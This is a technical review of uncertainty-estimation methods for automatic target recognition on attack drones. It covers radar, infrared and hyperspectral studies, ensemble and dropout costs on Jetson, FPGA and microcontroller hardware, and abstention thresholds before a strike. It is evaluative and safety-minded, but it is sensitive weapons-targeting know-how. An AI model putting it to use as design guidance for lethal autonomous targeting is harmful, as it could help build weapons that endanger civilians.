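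Target datasets usually contain few vehicles. MSTAR, the radar collection used for the FPGA classifier, has 2,747 training images and 2,425 test images of ten classes of army vehicle (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024, *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*), while ImageNet has more than a million photographs. In the usual MSTAR split, each class is a single physical vehicle, and the radar's downward angle was 17 degrees for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images. A network could therefore score very well by learning the peculiarities of ten individual vehicles and the ground around them. Every member of an ensemble could learn the same peculiarities, and the test would not reveal the problem.

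Test images can also be near-duplicates of training images. *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020) describes a US Army infrared dataset with video of ten categories of military and civilian vehicle at distances of 900 to 5,000 metres. In each video the vehicle drives two full circles, so the second repeats the first. If a circle takes one minute at 30 frames a second, the vehicle turns only 0.2 degrees between frames. If a developer then randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training and the rest to testing, 96% of the test frames will have an adjacent frame in the training set. Almost any method will be confident and correct on such frames, and an uncertainty threshold that flags 5% of them may flag far more of the real targets a drone later encounters. Holding out whole videos, or preferably whole vehicles and locations, avoids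 the problem.

Public studies of uncertainty estimation on infrared images of vehicles are hard to find. The 2020 paper generates and classifies views but does not estimate uncertainty. Results from ordinary cameras are a weak substitute because a vehicle's infrared appearance depends on which parts are warm, so the same tank looks different after a long drive than after a cold night.

Radar images depend heavily on viewing angle. *Explainable, Physics Aware, Trustworthy AI Paradigm Shift for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (Datcu, Huang et al., 2023) gives the example of a bridge over calm water. Radar signals bounce between the bridge and the water, so one bridge can appear as several parallel bright lines, much like several bridges seen from another direction. A score that flags a combine harvester as unfamiliar may therefore also flag a familiar tank seen from an angle missing from the training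 set.

### Ensembles trained on simulated radar images

Measured radar images are expensive to collect, so developers often add simulated ones. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) tests whether an ensemble can make up for the shortage of measured images. The three researchers, two of them at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, trained 25 ResNet-18 networks on simulated images of ten target types and three other types labelled only as unknown. In some versions, they added up to 250 measured images to the training data. They tested on measured images, including some of vehicle types absent from training.

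Their score was the magnitude of the feature vector entering each network's last layer, averaged over the networks. Training pushes this magnitude towards zero for unknown vehicles and makes it large for targets, so the score does not measure disagreement between the networks.

| Measured training images | Networks | AUROC, unknown vehicles | Accuracy, ten target types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.823 | 43.2% |
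| 0 | 25 | 0.797 | 35.2% |
| 250 | 1 | 0.912 | 86.2% |
| 250 | 25 | 0.952 | 92.2% |

The ensemble beat the single network on both measures with 250 measured images but did worse on both with none, probably because all its members had learned the same errors from the simulator. The evidence that it did worse is fairly weak, since each single-network figure comes from one training run, which may have been lucky. Flynn and colleagues write that ensembling improved AUROC at every amount of measured data, which conflicts with their own figures for no measured images.

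The gain from measured images may also be smaller in practice. The 250 training images came from the same collection as the test images, so some may have been near-duplicates. Even with an AUROC of 0.952, the ensemble labelled only 74% of all test images correctly when it had to reject unknown vehicles, largely because it misclassified many of these vehicles as one of two target types.

### Bayesian radar classifiers

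*Improved explainability through uncertainty estimation in automatic target recognition of SAR images*, a 2021 master's dissertation at the University of Pretoria, compared a Bayesian convolutional network with an ordinary one. The Bayesian network was less accurate, at 93.1% against 96.8%. On data unlike the training set, the ordinary network was overconfident, while the Bayesian network's uncertainty estimates indicated low confidence.

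The dissertation also used a Bayesian detector to map uncertainty across radar scenes from South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research. Uncertainty was highest near shadows and large groups of trees. The dissertation reports that retraining the detector on mistakes it was uncertain about lowered its overall uncertainty but also reduced its detection performance. Lower uncertainty after retraining therefore doesn't by itself show that a detector has improved.

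Ye and colleagues at the University of Southern California and the Army Research Laboratory used disagreement among weight samples to flag MSTAR images that had been manipulated to mislead the classifier. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 20% of normal images, the method caught 81% to 92% of manipulated ones, depending on the network and the manipulation. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10%, it caught 66% to 86%.

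If manipulation were rare, most alarms at these rates would be false. In a set of 1,000 images with 10 manipulated, the 20% setting would catch 8 or 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag 198 of the other 990. Ye and colleagues also used manipulated examples to choose the threshold, so it might work less well on a kind of manipulation the developer had not anticipated.

### Dropout on ship wakes and surface mines

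In *Uncertainty Quantification in Data Fusion Classifier for Ship-Wake Detection* (2024), researchers at Virginia Tech tested Monte Carlo dropout on simulated radar images of ship wakes. They used 134 of their 224 images for training and rotated these in steps of 45 degrees. They then tested the network at 30, 60 and 105 degrees, angles it had not seen, and ran each test image through it 100 times.

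Averaging the 100 predictions lowered a standard measure of classification quality by 1% on average across seven combinations of radar bands. The spread of the predictions was also an unreliable warning, because unfamiliar images with a wake often had a similar spread to ordinary images without one.

A third approach, which compared the whole distribution of the 100 predictions with the distributions from validation images of each class, worked better. Its score was the largest gap between the cumulative distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. One wake image scored 0.47 at a familiar angle and 1.0 after a 30-degree rotation. The software treated images that scored above 0.9 against both classes as unfamiliar. This improved classification quality by an average of 12%, but made the result for one radar band about 12% worse.

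The improvement depends on a special feature of the task, which is that open sea looks much the same at any angle. The researchers could therefore assume that every unfamiliar image contained a wake, and the software labelled it as one. A weapon that followed this rule would treat unfamiliar objects as targets rather than abstain. Rotating a finished image also poorly imitates a ship on a different heading, because a real turn changes how the wake reflects the radar signal.

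Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), a team led from the Rochester Institute of Technology, applied Monte Carlo dropout to humanitarian demining in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*. They used 5,952 simulated images of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. They placed dropout only before the last layer of a ResNet-50 and ran each image through the network 100 times.

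The results are individual examples, with no detection rates. One clean image had an uncertainty of 0.222. Five manipulated versions of it, all misclassified, scored 0.278, 0.434, 0.555, 2.454 and 5.614. A noisy image that the network classified correctly scored 0.839, higher than three of the five mistakes. Any threshold low enough to catch all five mistakes would also reject that correct answer. The noisy images came from the training set, so they did not test how the network responds to new noisy images.

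The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so scores of 2 or 5 probably measure the spread of logits. A developer could not compare them with a threshold set on probabilities.

### Sandia's tests on hyperspectral images

A hyperspectral camera records dozens or hundreds of narrow wavelength bands for each pixel, which can reveal a material even when it covers only part of the pixel. In *Hyperspectral Image Target Detection Using Deep Ensembles for Robust Uncertainty Quantification*, Sahay, Ries and colleagues tested ensembles on this task at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They inserted discs of green paint into a simulated suburban scene and trained the ensembles on half of it, under one atmosphere at noon. They tested them on the other half under three atmospheres and at three times of day.

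They compared a Bayesian network, fitted by slow sampling, with two ensembles of ten networks each, one fully connected and one convolutional. For each pixel, they calculated an 80% interval around the predicted probability of paint. A pixel counted as high-confidence if the whole interval lay above 0.8 or below 0.2.

| Test scene | Bayesian network | Fully connected ensemble | Convolutional ensemble |
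|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 81% | 99% | 91% |
| Sub-Arctic atmosphere, 15:45 | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Tropical atmosphere, 14:30 | 50% | 96% | 91% |

The ensembles' confidence barely changed with the conditions, while the Bayesian network's fell sharply in the tropical scenes but rose in one sub-Arctic scene. The ensembles' steady confidence is a fault only if their answers became worse. In another sub-Arctic scene, the ensembles separated the faintest targets from the background better than the Bayesian network did, with an AUROC about 0.1 higher. But the published detection rates are averages over all nine scenes, so they don't show whether the ensembles' confidence was justified in each one. Sahay and colleagues suspect that the fully connected ensemble was overconfident.

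The interval formula that Sahay and colleagues used probably contributed, because it calculates an interval for the members' average rather than for the spread among members. Suppose ten members give a pixel an average probability of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The formula divides the standard deviation by √10, so the upper limit of an 80% interval is 0.18 and the pixel qualifies as high-confidence, despite substantial disagreement. An 80% interval for the spread among members would reach 0.10 + 1.28 × 0.20 = 0.36, and the pixel would not qualify. Adding members narrows the interval for the average, even if they disagree just as much.

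*Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems*, by Ries, Michalenko and colleagues, compared five methods on the same simulated scene under the same conditions. The share of high-confidence pixels was 81% for the sampled Bayesian network, 78% for networks trained on random resamples of the data, 74% for dropout, 71% for a deep ensemble and 27% for variational inference. The test scene had more than 1.5 million pixels, so the choice of method changed whether at least 800,000 of them counted as high-confidence.

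Ries and colleagues could not tell from the scene which method was right, because nobody knew the true probability for each pixel. So they ran a second test on artificial two-dimensional data with known probabilities. A good 90% interval should contain the true probability 90% of the time.

| Method | Intervals containing the true probability | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled Bayesian network | 91% | 0.04 |
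| Resampled training data | 84% | 0.04 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 67% | 0.04 |
| Variational inference | 59% | 0.08 |
| Deep ensemble | 48% | 0.04 |

The deep ensemble had the least reliable intervals, although no method had a lower calibration error. Its members all trained on the same data, so their spread did not reflect how predictions would vary with a different training set. Resampling the training data adds that variation, and here it gave much better intervals with the same amount of training. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found that resampling made their ensembles worse, but they evaluated the predictions, not the intervals. The second test used networks with two layers of ten units, so its results may have little bearing on image classifiers.

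### Drones, birds and overhead scenes

Sandia researchers also used deep ensembles to tell drones from birds in camera images collected in the field. In *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems Using Deep Ensembles* (2022), Sahay, Birch and colleagues report accurate classification, with low uncertainty on ordinary test images and high uncertainty on shifted ones. They made the shifted images by perturbing the ordinary ones, so they did not test a new kind of bird, camera or background. Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026) used drone detection as a case study for certifying AI systems by measuring their uncertainty.

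The most direct recent comparison uses overhead images of land cover, such as fields and housing. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief on-off pulses. These networks can save energy on specialised chips. The training images came from EuroSAT, a satellite collection, and the unfamiliar ones came from other overhead collections.

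They also proposed a way to make heads on a shared backbone differ. Each head learns to label clear images correctly, while a second loss term encourages disagreement between heads on blurred copies. The table gives AUROC and, in brackets, FPR95, which here is the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar. The unfamiliar images are from UCM, a land-use collection, and each of the two columns shows a different network design.

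| Method | Spikformer | ResNet19 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.895 (44%) | 0.890 (44%) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 (34%) | 0.889 (43%) |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.915 (39%) | 0.895 (43%) |
| Distance from training features | 0.951 (23%) | 0.834 (65%) |
| Five separate networks | 0.948 (24%) | 0.918 (34%) |
| One backbone, five disagreeing heads | 0.948 (23%) | 0.899 (39%) |
| Three backbones, five disagreeing heads each | 0.971 (15%) | 0.921 (32%) |

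The ranking of the methods depended on the network design. With Spikformer, distance from the training features did slightly better than the five-network ensemble, but with ResNet19 it did worse than a single network. Laplace and dropout clearly helped with only one of the two designs. The disagreeing heads looked promising, but their advantage was less consistent on scenes that resembled the training classes. On those scenes, with ResNet19 and disagreement as the score, the three-backbone version accepted 39% of unfamiliar images, compared with 31% for the five-network ensemble.

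Anumasa and colleagues also provide some of the missing evidence on whether disagreement or ordinary confidence is the better score. For the five-network ensemble on UCM, the two were almost equal, with Spikformer AUROCs of 0.952 for disagreement and 0.948 for confidence. For dropout, disagreement was much worse, at 0.859 against 0.921, so a developer using dropout should not assume that disagreement is the better score.

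### Real changes, artificial changes and missing measurements

The studies differ greatly in how realistic their test conditions were.

| Task | Test images | What changed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Radar vehicles, Air Force | Measured | Simulated to measured images; new vehicle types |
| Radar vehicles, Army | Measured | Deliberate manipulation |
| Ship wakes | Simulated | Digital rotation |
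| Surface mines | Simulated | Noise and deliberate manipulation |
| Hyperspectral, ensembles | Simulated | Atmosphere and time of day |
| Hyperspectral, five methods | Simulated | Nothing |
| Drones and birds | Camera | Deliberate perturbation |
| Overhead scenes | Satellite and aerial | New collections and scene types |

Only the Air Force study tested a change to real images of military vehicles. It compared ensembles with single networks but did not test dropout or a Laplace approximation. The hyperspectral ensemble study covered changes in weather and light, but only in simulation. The overhead-scene study used real images and several methods, but it classified land-cover types, which are very different from vehicles. No study appears to have compared several methods on measured images of vehicles with a new season, place or sensor at test time.

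There is even less evidence on hardware. The ship-wake and mine studies used an NVIDIA T400 and an RTX A4000, both graphics cards for desktop workstations. Anumasa and colleagues counted weights and network runs, which they describe as substitutes for hardware measurements. None of the studies is known to report detection quality together with time or energy on a computer that a small drone could carry.

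Separate papers from the same two institutions examined hardware performance and uncertainty on MSTAR. The FPGA study measured speed and energy but not uncertainty, while Ye and colleagues tested uncertainty using larger networks that must run several times per image.

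## What does each method cost in time, memory and energy?

Few researchers have measured uncertainty methods on a computer that a drone could carry, and the most complete public set of figures comes from robotics. In *UfM*, Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026) ran deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and BatchEnsemble on a Jetson AGX Orin, the largest of NVIDIA's Orin modules, in its 30 W mode. Their networks estimated depth, the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows, rather than recognising targets. The time, memory and energy figures therefore apply better to a classifier of similar size than the error scores do.

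### Ten networks on a Jetson

The main network, based on ResNet50, took 27 ms per forward pass, and its weights occupied 138 MB. Sudhakar and colleagues trained it on indoor scenes and tested it on 100 video sequences from a different indoor dataset. They measured time and energy on the Jetson, but memory and error scores on a desktop computer.

They used three error scores, and lower is better for each. Negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes heavily. For a depth error of 1 metre, the penalty is 11.8 if the network gives a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, but 1.4 if it gives 1 metre. The interval calibration error measures the gap between the predicted probability that the true depth is within 25% of the estimate and how often it is. The quantile calibration error measures, for example, how far the true depth is from falling below the predicted 90th percentile 90% of the time.

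| Method | Added energy per image | Added memory | Negative log-likelihood | Interval calibration error | Quantile calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network that also predicts noise | 10 mJ | 0.01 MB | 4.10 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Dropout, ten samples | 1,854 mJ | 0.01 MB | 3.87 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| BatchEnsemble, ten members | 1,580 mJ | 2 MB | 2.15 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Deep ensemble, ten members | 1,857 mJ | 1,245 MB | 1.33 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

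Dropout used practically as much energy as the deep ensemble and barely improved on a single network. The ensemble had clearly the lowest negative log-likelihood and the lowest interval calibration error, but all four methods were within 0.02 of each other on the quantile measure. Sudhakar and colleagues warn that this measure can hide errors in opposite directions, which may be why the ensemble shows no lead on it.

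BatchEnsemble did better than dropout in the study by Sudhakar and colleagues, possibly because they applied dropout only in the decoder, the later part of the network, which turns features into a depth map. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* found the reverse for calibration on corrupted photographs.

None of the extra computation helped much when the scenes changed completely. On outdoor sequences of forests, cities and roads, the indoor-trained networks predicted almost no pixels accurately, yet the ensemble's uncertainty stayed comparatively low. Its members had learned the scale of rooms, and their spread cannot exceed the range of values they predict, so their estimates might differ by a metre while all of them were wrong by tens of metres.

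### How the cost grows with each member

The ensemble adds nine extra networks, each of which adds about 28 ms, 206 mJ and 138 MB. Sudhakar and colleagues also measured FastDepth, a much smaller network that took 12 ms per pass and used 16 MB. Nine extra FastDepth networks added 112 ms, 608 mJ and 143 MB, or about 12 ms, 68 mJ and 16 MB each. The table applies these per-network figures to other ensemble sizes, assuming that the networks run one after another.

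| Members | ResNet50 time | Images per second | Memory | FastDepth time | Images per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 ms | 37 | 138 MB | 12 ms | 83 | 16 MB |
| 2 | 55 ms | 18 | 277 MB | 24 ms | 41 | 32 MB |
| 3 | 83 ms | 12 | 415 MB | 37 ms | 27 | 47 MB |
| 5 | 139 ms | 7 | 692 MB | 62 ms | 16 | 79 MB |
| 10 | 279 ms | 4 | 1,383 MB | 124 ms | 8 | 158 MB |

At 30 frames a second, the hardware can run one ResNet50 or two FastDepth networks per frame. Three FastDepth networks take a few milliseconds too long, though a developer might recover that time by shrinking the images slightly. The Orin Nano found in small drones has at most half the AGX Orin's memory bandwidth, so the same networks would probably take longer on it.

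Time is a tighter limit than energy for a drone of moderate size. Running nine extra ResNet50 members on one image uses 1,857 mJ, enough to run 200 W motors for about 9 milliseconds. The GPU drew 7.4 W while running them, less than 4% of the motors' power. But running all ten members on every frame at 30 frames a second would take about 56 W for the nine extra members alone, nearly twice the module's 30 W limit.

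### Why shared weights save little energy

BatchEnsemble reduced the added memory from 1,245 MB to 2 MB but reduced the added energy by only 15%. The ten members share one stored weight matrix per layer, but the processor still has to apply it once for each member. Loading each weight once for all ten members saves some energy, though the extra multipliers offset part of that saving.

Sharing weights can still save time on a processor with idle capacity, as GroupEnsemble did on a workstation card.

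Dropout should have used less energy than it did. Only the decoder had random masks, so the software could have run the earlier layers once and repeated only the decoder. Judging by the energy figure, it seems to have run the whole network on every pass.

### One member per frame

Sudhakar and colleagues designed an alternative that needs only one forward pass per image. The software rotates through ten ensemble members, running one on each video frame. Successive frames show mostly the same surfaces, so the software can compare different members' predictions for the same place.

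After each pass, the software groups neighbouring pixels into regions and describes each region by a three-dimensional Gaussian. It then uses the camera's position to project the stored regions from earlier frames onto the current image, and pairs the old and new regions that overlap. The disagreement for each pair is the squared distance between the two centres plus a term for the difference in their shapes. The software adds a running average of this disagreement to the noise that the network predicts.

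With ten ResNet50 members, this method added 66 mJ per image, under 4% of the energy that the ordinary ensemble added. It took 2 ms on the GPU and 24 ms on the main processor. If the main processor works on one frame while the GPU starts the next, the system can keep up with 30 frames a second, although each score arrives about 53 ms after the image. Keeping track of past frames can itself be slow. An earlier version of the method, which stored individual points instead of regions, took 128 ms of processor time.

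Negative log-likelihood also improved, from the ordinary ensemble's 1.33 to 0.96, and the interval calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.12. Accuracy dropped from 70% to 68% of pixels because the software no longer averages ten predictions.

Because all ten networks still have to stay in memory, Sudhakar and colleagues tried the same comparison with a single network, whose predictions also vary as the camera moves. This added 61 mJ and well under 1 MB, and the interval calibration error was 0.13, almost as low as with ten networks. Most of the improvement in calibration seems to come from seeing the scene from different positions, not from having different networks. The single-network version ran at 30 frames a second on a miniature car with a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobby computer, and used 63 mJ per image.

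### Why moving objects break the comparison

The method assumes that nothing in the scene moves except the camera. If a truck drives at 10 m/s and the camera records 30 frames a second, the truck moves 0.33 metres between frames, so two correct depth estimates place it 0.33 metres apart. The software records the same disagreement as it would if the network had misplaced a parked truck by that distance. Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it for future work.

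Two further weaknesses matter on an attack drone. An object that has just come into view starts with a low score, because a region that has appeared in only one frame has no disagreement. The software also needs to know how the camera moved, and the scores got worse as Sudhakar and colleagues added errors to the camera's position and orientation.

A classifier could also rotate its ensemble members if it had a tracker that reliably followed the same vehicle from frame to frame. The scene wouldn't need to be static, because a vehicle's class doesn't change as it moves. Sudhakar and colleagues cite a 2018 method by Huang and colleagues that does something similar with dropout, following pixels through a video to avoid repeated passes on each frame.

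Rotating through five ensemble members, one per frame, takes 167 ms at 30 frames a second, during which a drone at 20 m/s flies 3.3 metres. Running all five on one image would take about as long on the Karlskoga drone's computer, but the detector would miss the frames in between. Rotation lets it process every frame, but no two members process the same image. If one outputs "tank" and the next "truck", the cause could be a difference between the members or a puff of smoke between the frames.

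### Dropout on programmable logic

An FPGA can run dropout samples quickly if its circuit avoids repeated work. In *High-Performance FPGA-based Accelerator for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Fan, Ferianc and colleagues (2021) built a circuit that stores the result of the layers before the first random mask so that every sample can reuse it. A simple shift register produces a stream of random bits that are 1 half the time, and combining two streams with an AND gate gives a dropout rate of 0.25.

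The test network was a slimmed-down ResNet-18 that classified CIFAR-10 photographs. One full pass took about 0.45 ms. With dropout only near the end of the network, 100 samples took 1.22 ms with stored results and 44.97 ms without them. With dropout in the last two-thirds of the layers, 50 samples took 18.90 ms with stored results and 22.48 ms without them. With stored results, sampling is therefore much faster when dropout is limited to the late layers. This difference matters because the two placements do not give equally good warnings.

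| Layers with dropout | Samples | Time | Entropy on random noise | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | 3 | 0.47 ms | 0.36 | 4.9% | 92.8% |
| Last only | 8 | 0.50 ms | 0.38 | 4.7% | 92.9% |
| Last two-thirds | 3 | 1.20 ms | 1.05 | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Last half | 100 | 32.04 ms | 1.27 | 2.7% | 91.1% |

Entropy on noise should be high, and its maximum for ten classes is 2.30. Increasing the last-layer samples from three to eight changed almost nothing. Three samples through two-thirds of the network nearly tripled the entropy and took no longer than 100 last-layer samples, but accuracy fell by almost three percentage points. For a developer with a millisecond available, the position of the dropout layers appears to matter more than the number of samples. However, random noise is an easy test, and Fan and colleagues did not try unfamiliar objects. Their board drew 45 W, more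 than an Orin Nano or Orin NX.

*Hardware-Aware Neural Dropout Search for Reliable Uncertainty Prediction on FPGA* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reports much lower power, 3.9 W. The design took 0.9 ms and about 4 mJ to classify a handwritten digit with three samples, compared with 134 mJ on a desktop GPU. These are estimates from the design software, not measurements on a running board, and classifying digits needs only a tiny network.

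Zhang and colleagues also compared kinds of dropout on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Dropout with fixed masks, as in Masksembles, had an ECE of 3.6%, compared with 7.4% for ordinary random dropout, and took the same time. But entropy on random noise was 0.63 with fixed masks and 0.99 with random ones. A search for the best-calibrated circuit would therefore have chosen the one whose predictions showed the least uncertainty on noise.

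### A ferroelectric design for rescue drones

*A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ, Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (Enciso, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip designed for drones that search for missing people. The chip would do the multiplications inside the memory that holds the weights, which avoids moving the weights to a separate processor. The memory is made of ferroelectric transistors, which keep their state without power.

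A Bayesian network needs a fresh random number for every uncertain weight in every sample. In this design, each such weight has sixteen small transistors that the manufacturer sets once to random states. A shared circuit selects eight of them at a time, and their combined current is the random number. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight from sixteen, and the resulting currents roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. The chip never has to rewrite the transistors. Enciso and colleagues calculate that constant rewriting would wear out even very durable ones within 30 hours.

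Nobody has built the complete chip. Enciso and colleagues made and measured individual transistors, simulated one memory block, and extrapolated to the whole system. They estimate 3.70 mJ and 13.8 ms per frame for YOLO26n, a small object detector, with 20 samples of its last layer. These figures exclude the softmax and attention calculations, which the memory blocks cannot perform. They are also for a future chip running a small network, so comparing them directly with the Jetson measurements would exaggerate the chip's advantage.

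In software tests on aerial photographs of people, the Bayesian detector found people about as well as an ordinary one, with a calibration error of 0.024 instead of 0.055. With artificial fog added, the error was 0.170 instead of 0.215. Using the measured, slightly imperfect random numbers made almost no difference. Enciso and colleagues trained the two detectors separately, so chance differences in training may explain part of the gap. They did not test unfamiliar objects or the effects of ageing. Temperature also shifts the average of the random numbers. The design corrects for that shift only once, but a drone's temperature changes during flight.

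### Microcontrollers

A microcontroller may not have enough memory for a second network. *QUTE* (2024) describes tests on two chips, the smaller with 256 KB for programs and weights. An ensemble of two networks took about twice as long to run as one network because a microcontroller can't run them in parallel. In one of three cases, the ensemble didn't fit on the smaller chip.

Whether an ensemble fits on the device depends on how much of a single network's memory holds weights. *QUTE* reports a four-layer network whose program code took up four times as much memory as its weights. If the members share that code, a second set of weights increases the total by only 20%. In a larger network, weights take up nearly all of the memory, so a second member nearly doubles the total.

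Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *TCUQ*, found the same pattern on the same two chips. The smaller chip could hold a deep ensemble for recognising spoken commands but not for classifying CIFAR-10 photographs. An early-exit ensemble, which adds extra classifiers partway through one network, did not fit for the photographs either.

Lamaakal and colleagues' method runs one network and computes an uncertainty score by comparing each output with those from one, two and four inputs earlier. The score rises when the class probabilities, the predicted class or the internal features change quickly, or when confidence is low. The method might suit a drone's video stream, but if the network confidently labelled a combine harvester "tank" in every frame, the score would be low. The paper gives conflicting figures for the time the method saves. On the larger chip, it is 31% to 38% faster than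 a deep ensemble in one passage and 22% faster in another. The paper's result on which methods fit on the hardware is more useful than these timings.

### What 8-bit arithmetic does to disagreement

Developers usually convert a network's weights from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers before putting it on a small computer. This would reduce the memory needed for ten ResNet50 members from 1,383 MB to about 346 MB. Each pass also tends to run faster. If it took half as long, a developer could run two members in the time one took before conversion.

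Rounding can create small disagreements between ensemble members as well as hide them. Suppose an 8-bit number represents the lead of the "tank" logit over the "truck" logit in steps of 0.125. If two members give leads of 4.05 and 4.07, these round to 4.000 and 4.125, so the difference grows from 0.02 to 0.125. That change is small, but with 4 bits over the same range, the steps are 2 units wide and rounding can erase or exaggerate substantial differences.

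The published evidence mostly concerns precision below 8 bits. *On the Effects of Quantisation on Model Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports that every method it tested collapsed in one experiment when the values passed between layers had 4 bits or fewer. All the methods except dropout collapsed when the weights had 3 bits or fewer. At full precision, the variational networks in *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) could distinguish familiar digits from unfamiliar images, and ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. They were much worse at the second task at 3 bits and failed completely at 2 bits. Accuracy on familiar digits suffered less than the uncertainty estimates, so a developer who checked only accuracy after conversion could miss the damage.

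Public measurements of how 8-bit conversion changes the disagreement among a deep ensemble's members are hard to find. Fan and colleagues used 8-bit arithmetic and still obtained low calibration errors with dropout, but they published no 32-bit results for comparison. An 8-bit ensemble may well work almost as well as the original, but that is an assumption until someone measures it on the converted networks.

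### The methods side by side

The table's energy figures come from Sudhakar and colleagues' ResNet50. They apply to each extra member or sample, except the rotation figure, which is the total. "None" means no known public measurement on a drone-sized computer.

Detection quality is the change in AUROC compared with a single network in the same study. All the networks were trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images are house numbers in most rows, but come from several collections for temperature scaling and the distance-aware networks. The figures for deep ensembles, dropout and BatchEnsemble are from *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, and the others are from the Daxberger, Laurent and Hofman studies. Small differences between rows from different studies mean little. In Laurent and colleagues' tests, for example, a deep ensemble gained 0.016, the same as Packed-Ensembles.

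| Method | Forward passes | Weights stored | Measured extra energy | Change in AUROC | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | One set and one number | None, but close to zero | +0.007 | Good on photographs; calibration weakens under severe shift |
| Deep ensemble | One per member | One set per member | 206 mJ | +0.031 | Good on photographs; thin on military imagery |
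| Monte Carlo dropout | One per sample, or less if only late layers have dropout | One set | 206 mJ | −0.009 | Many studies with mixed results |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 and a small calculation | One set and a covariance | None | +0.002 | Several studies with mixed results |
| BatchEnsemble | One per member, run as a batch | One set and multipliers | 176 mJ | −0.005 | Studies conflict |
| MIMO | 1 | About one set | None | +0.005 | Few studies; needs spare network capacity |
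| Packed-Ensembles | 1 | About one set or less | None | +0.016 | Few studies, which conflict |
| Distance-aware networks | 1 and a small calculation | One set and feature statistics | None | −0.028 (SNGP), +0.023 (DDU) | Studies conflict |
| Rotation over frames | 1 | One set per member | 66 mJ in total | Not tested | One study of depth in static scenes |

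## What should a reviewer require before anyone relies on the score?

A reviewer has to examine the whole abstention rule as well as the score, including the mix of objects the weapon will meet and what the weapon does after a warning.

### From a score to a decision

For each detection, the software compares the score u with a threshold τ:

abstain if u > τ, otherwise continue

The developer chooses τ by running the network on test images and looking at how the scores of familiar and unfamiliar objects overlap. A lower τ catches more unfamiliar objects but also blocks more attacks on real targets.

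The best balance depends on how much worse a wrong strike is than a missed target, which no network can work out. Suppose a commander considers a strike on a civilian vehicle k times as bad as letting a real target go. If p is the chance that the detection is wrong, continuing does less expected harm than aborting only when:

p < 1/(1 + k)

With k = 99, p has to be below 1%. The law of armed conflict restricts attacks whatever the value of k, so the formula can justify extra caution but can't make an attack lawful. A reviewer should ask who chose the threshold and what ratio it implies.

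### Why most warnings may be false

Suppose, for illustration, that the software makes 1,000 detections, 100 of them of unfamiliar objects, and the threshold catches 95 of those. If it also flags 20% of the 900 familiar objects, there are 180 false alarms, and about 35% of the warnings are right. If it flags 32%, there are 288 false alarms, and about 25% of the warnings are right. The lower false-alarm rate avoids 108 needless abstentions, but five unfamiliar objects, such as harvesters, still pass unflagged in both cases.

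A developer could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the rule could then be more dangerous even if a larger share of its warnings were right. At the threshold in Zamyatin and colleagues' tests, a deep ensemble accepted 95% of familiar photographs and about 20% of unfamiliar images of house numbers. At those rates, the same 1,000 detections would produce only 45 false alarms, and about 64% of warnings would be right, but 20 unfamiliar objects would pass instead of five.

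The mix of familiar and unfamiliar objects matters just as much. The table uses the same threshold throughout, which flags 95% of unfamiliar objects and 20% of familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar objects per 1,000 detections | Warnings that are right | Unfamiliar objects that pass | Their share of all objects that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.06% |
| 100 | 35% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 83% | 25 | 5.9% |
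| 900 | 98% | 45 | 36% |

The last row might describe a farming district full of vehicles that the developer never photographed. Almost every warning there is correct, yet more than a third of the objects that pass are unfamiliar. Passing the threshold doesn't by itself cause a strike, because the network must also label the object a target. But a rule that looks safe on a test range with few civilian vehicles may be unsafe in a town. The developer should report the last column for several plausible mixes of familiar and unfamiliar objects, because nobody knows the real mix in advance.

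### Testing the version that will fly

The tests should use the compiled, reduced-precision program on the actual processor, in the power mode it will use in flight. Conversion can change how much the ensemble members disagree, or remove dropout, without changing accuracy much. To check for this directly, testers can run the same images through the original and converted versions and count how often the decision to abstain differs. The reviewer also needs the longest delay before a score arrives, because a few scores can arrive too late even when the average delay is acceptable.

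A single network with temperature scaling should go through the same tests. For a fair comparison, the developer sets each method's threshold to flag the same share of familiar objects, then counts the unfamiliar objects that pass. If an ensemble lets through 5 of 100 and the single network 7, the difference could easily be chance, since 5 in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Even if none of 100 passed, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Supporting a claim that it is below 1% would take about 300 independent objects without a failure.

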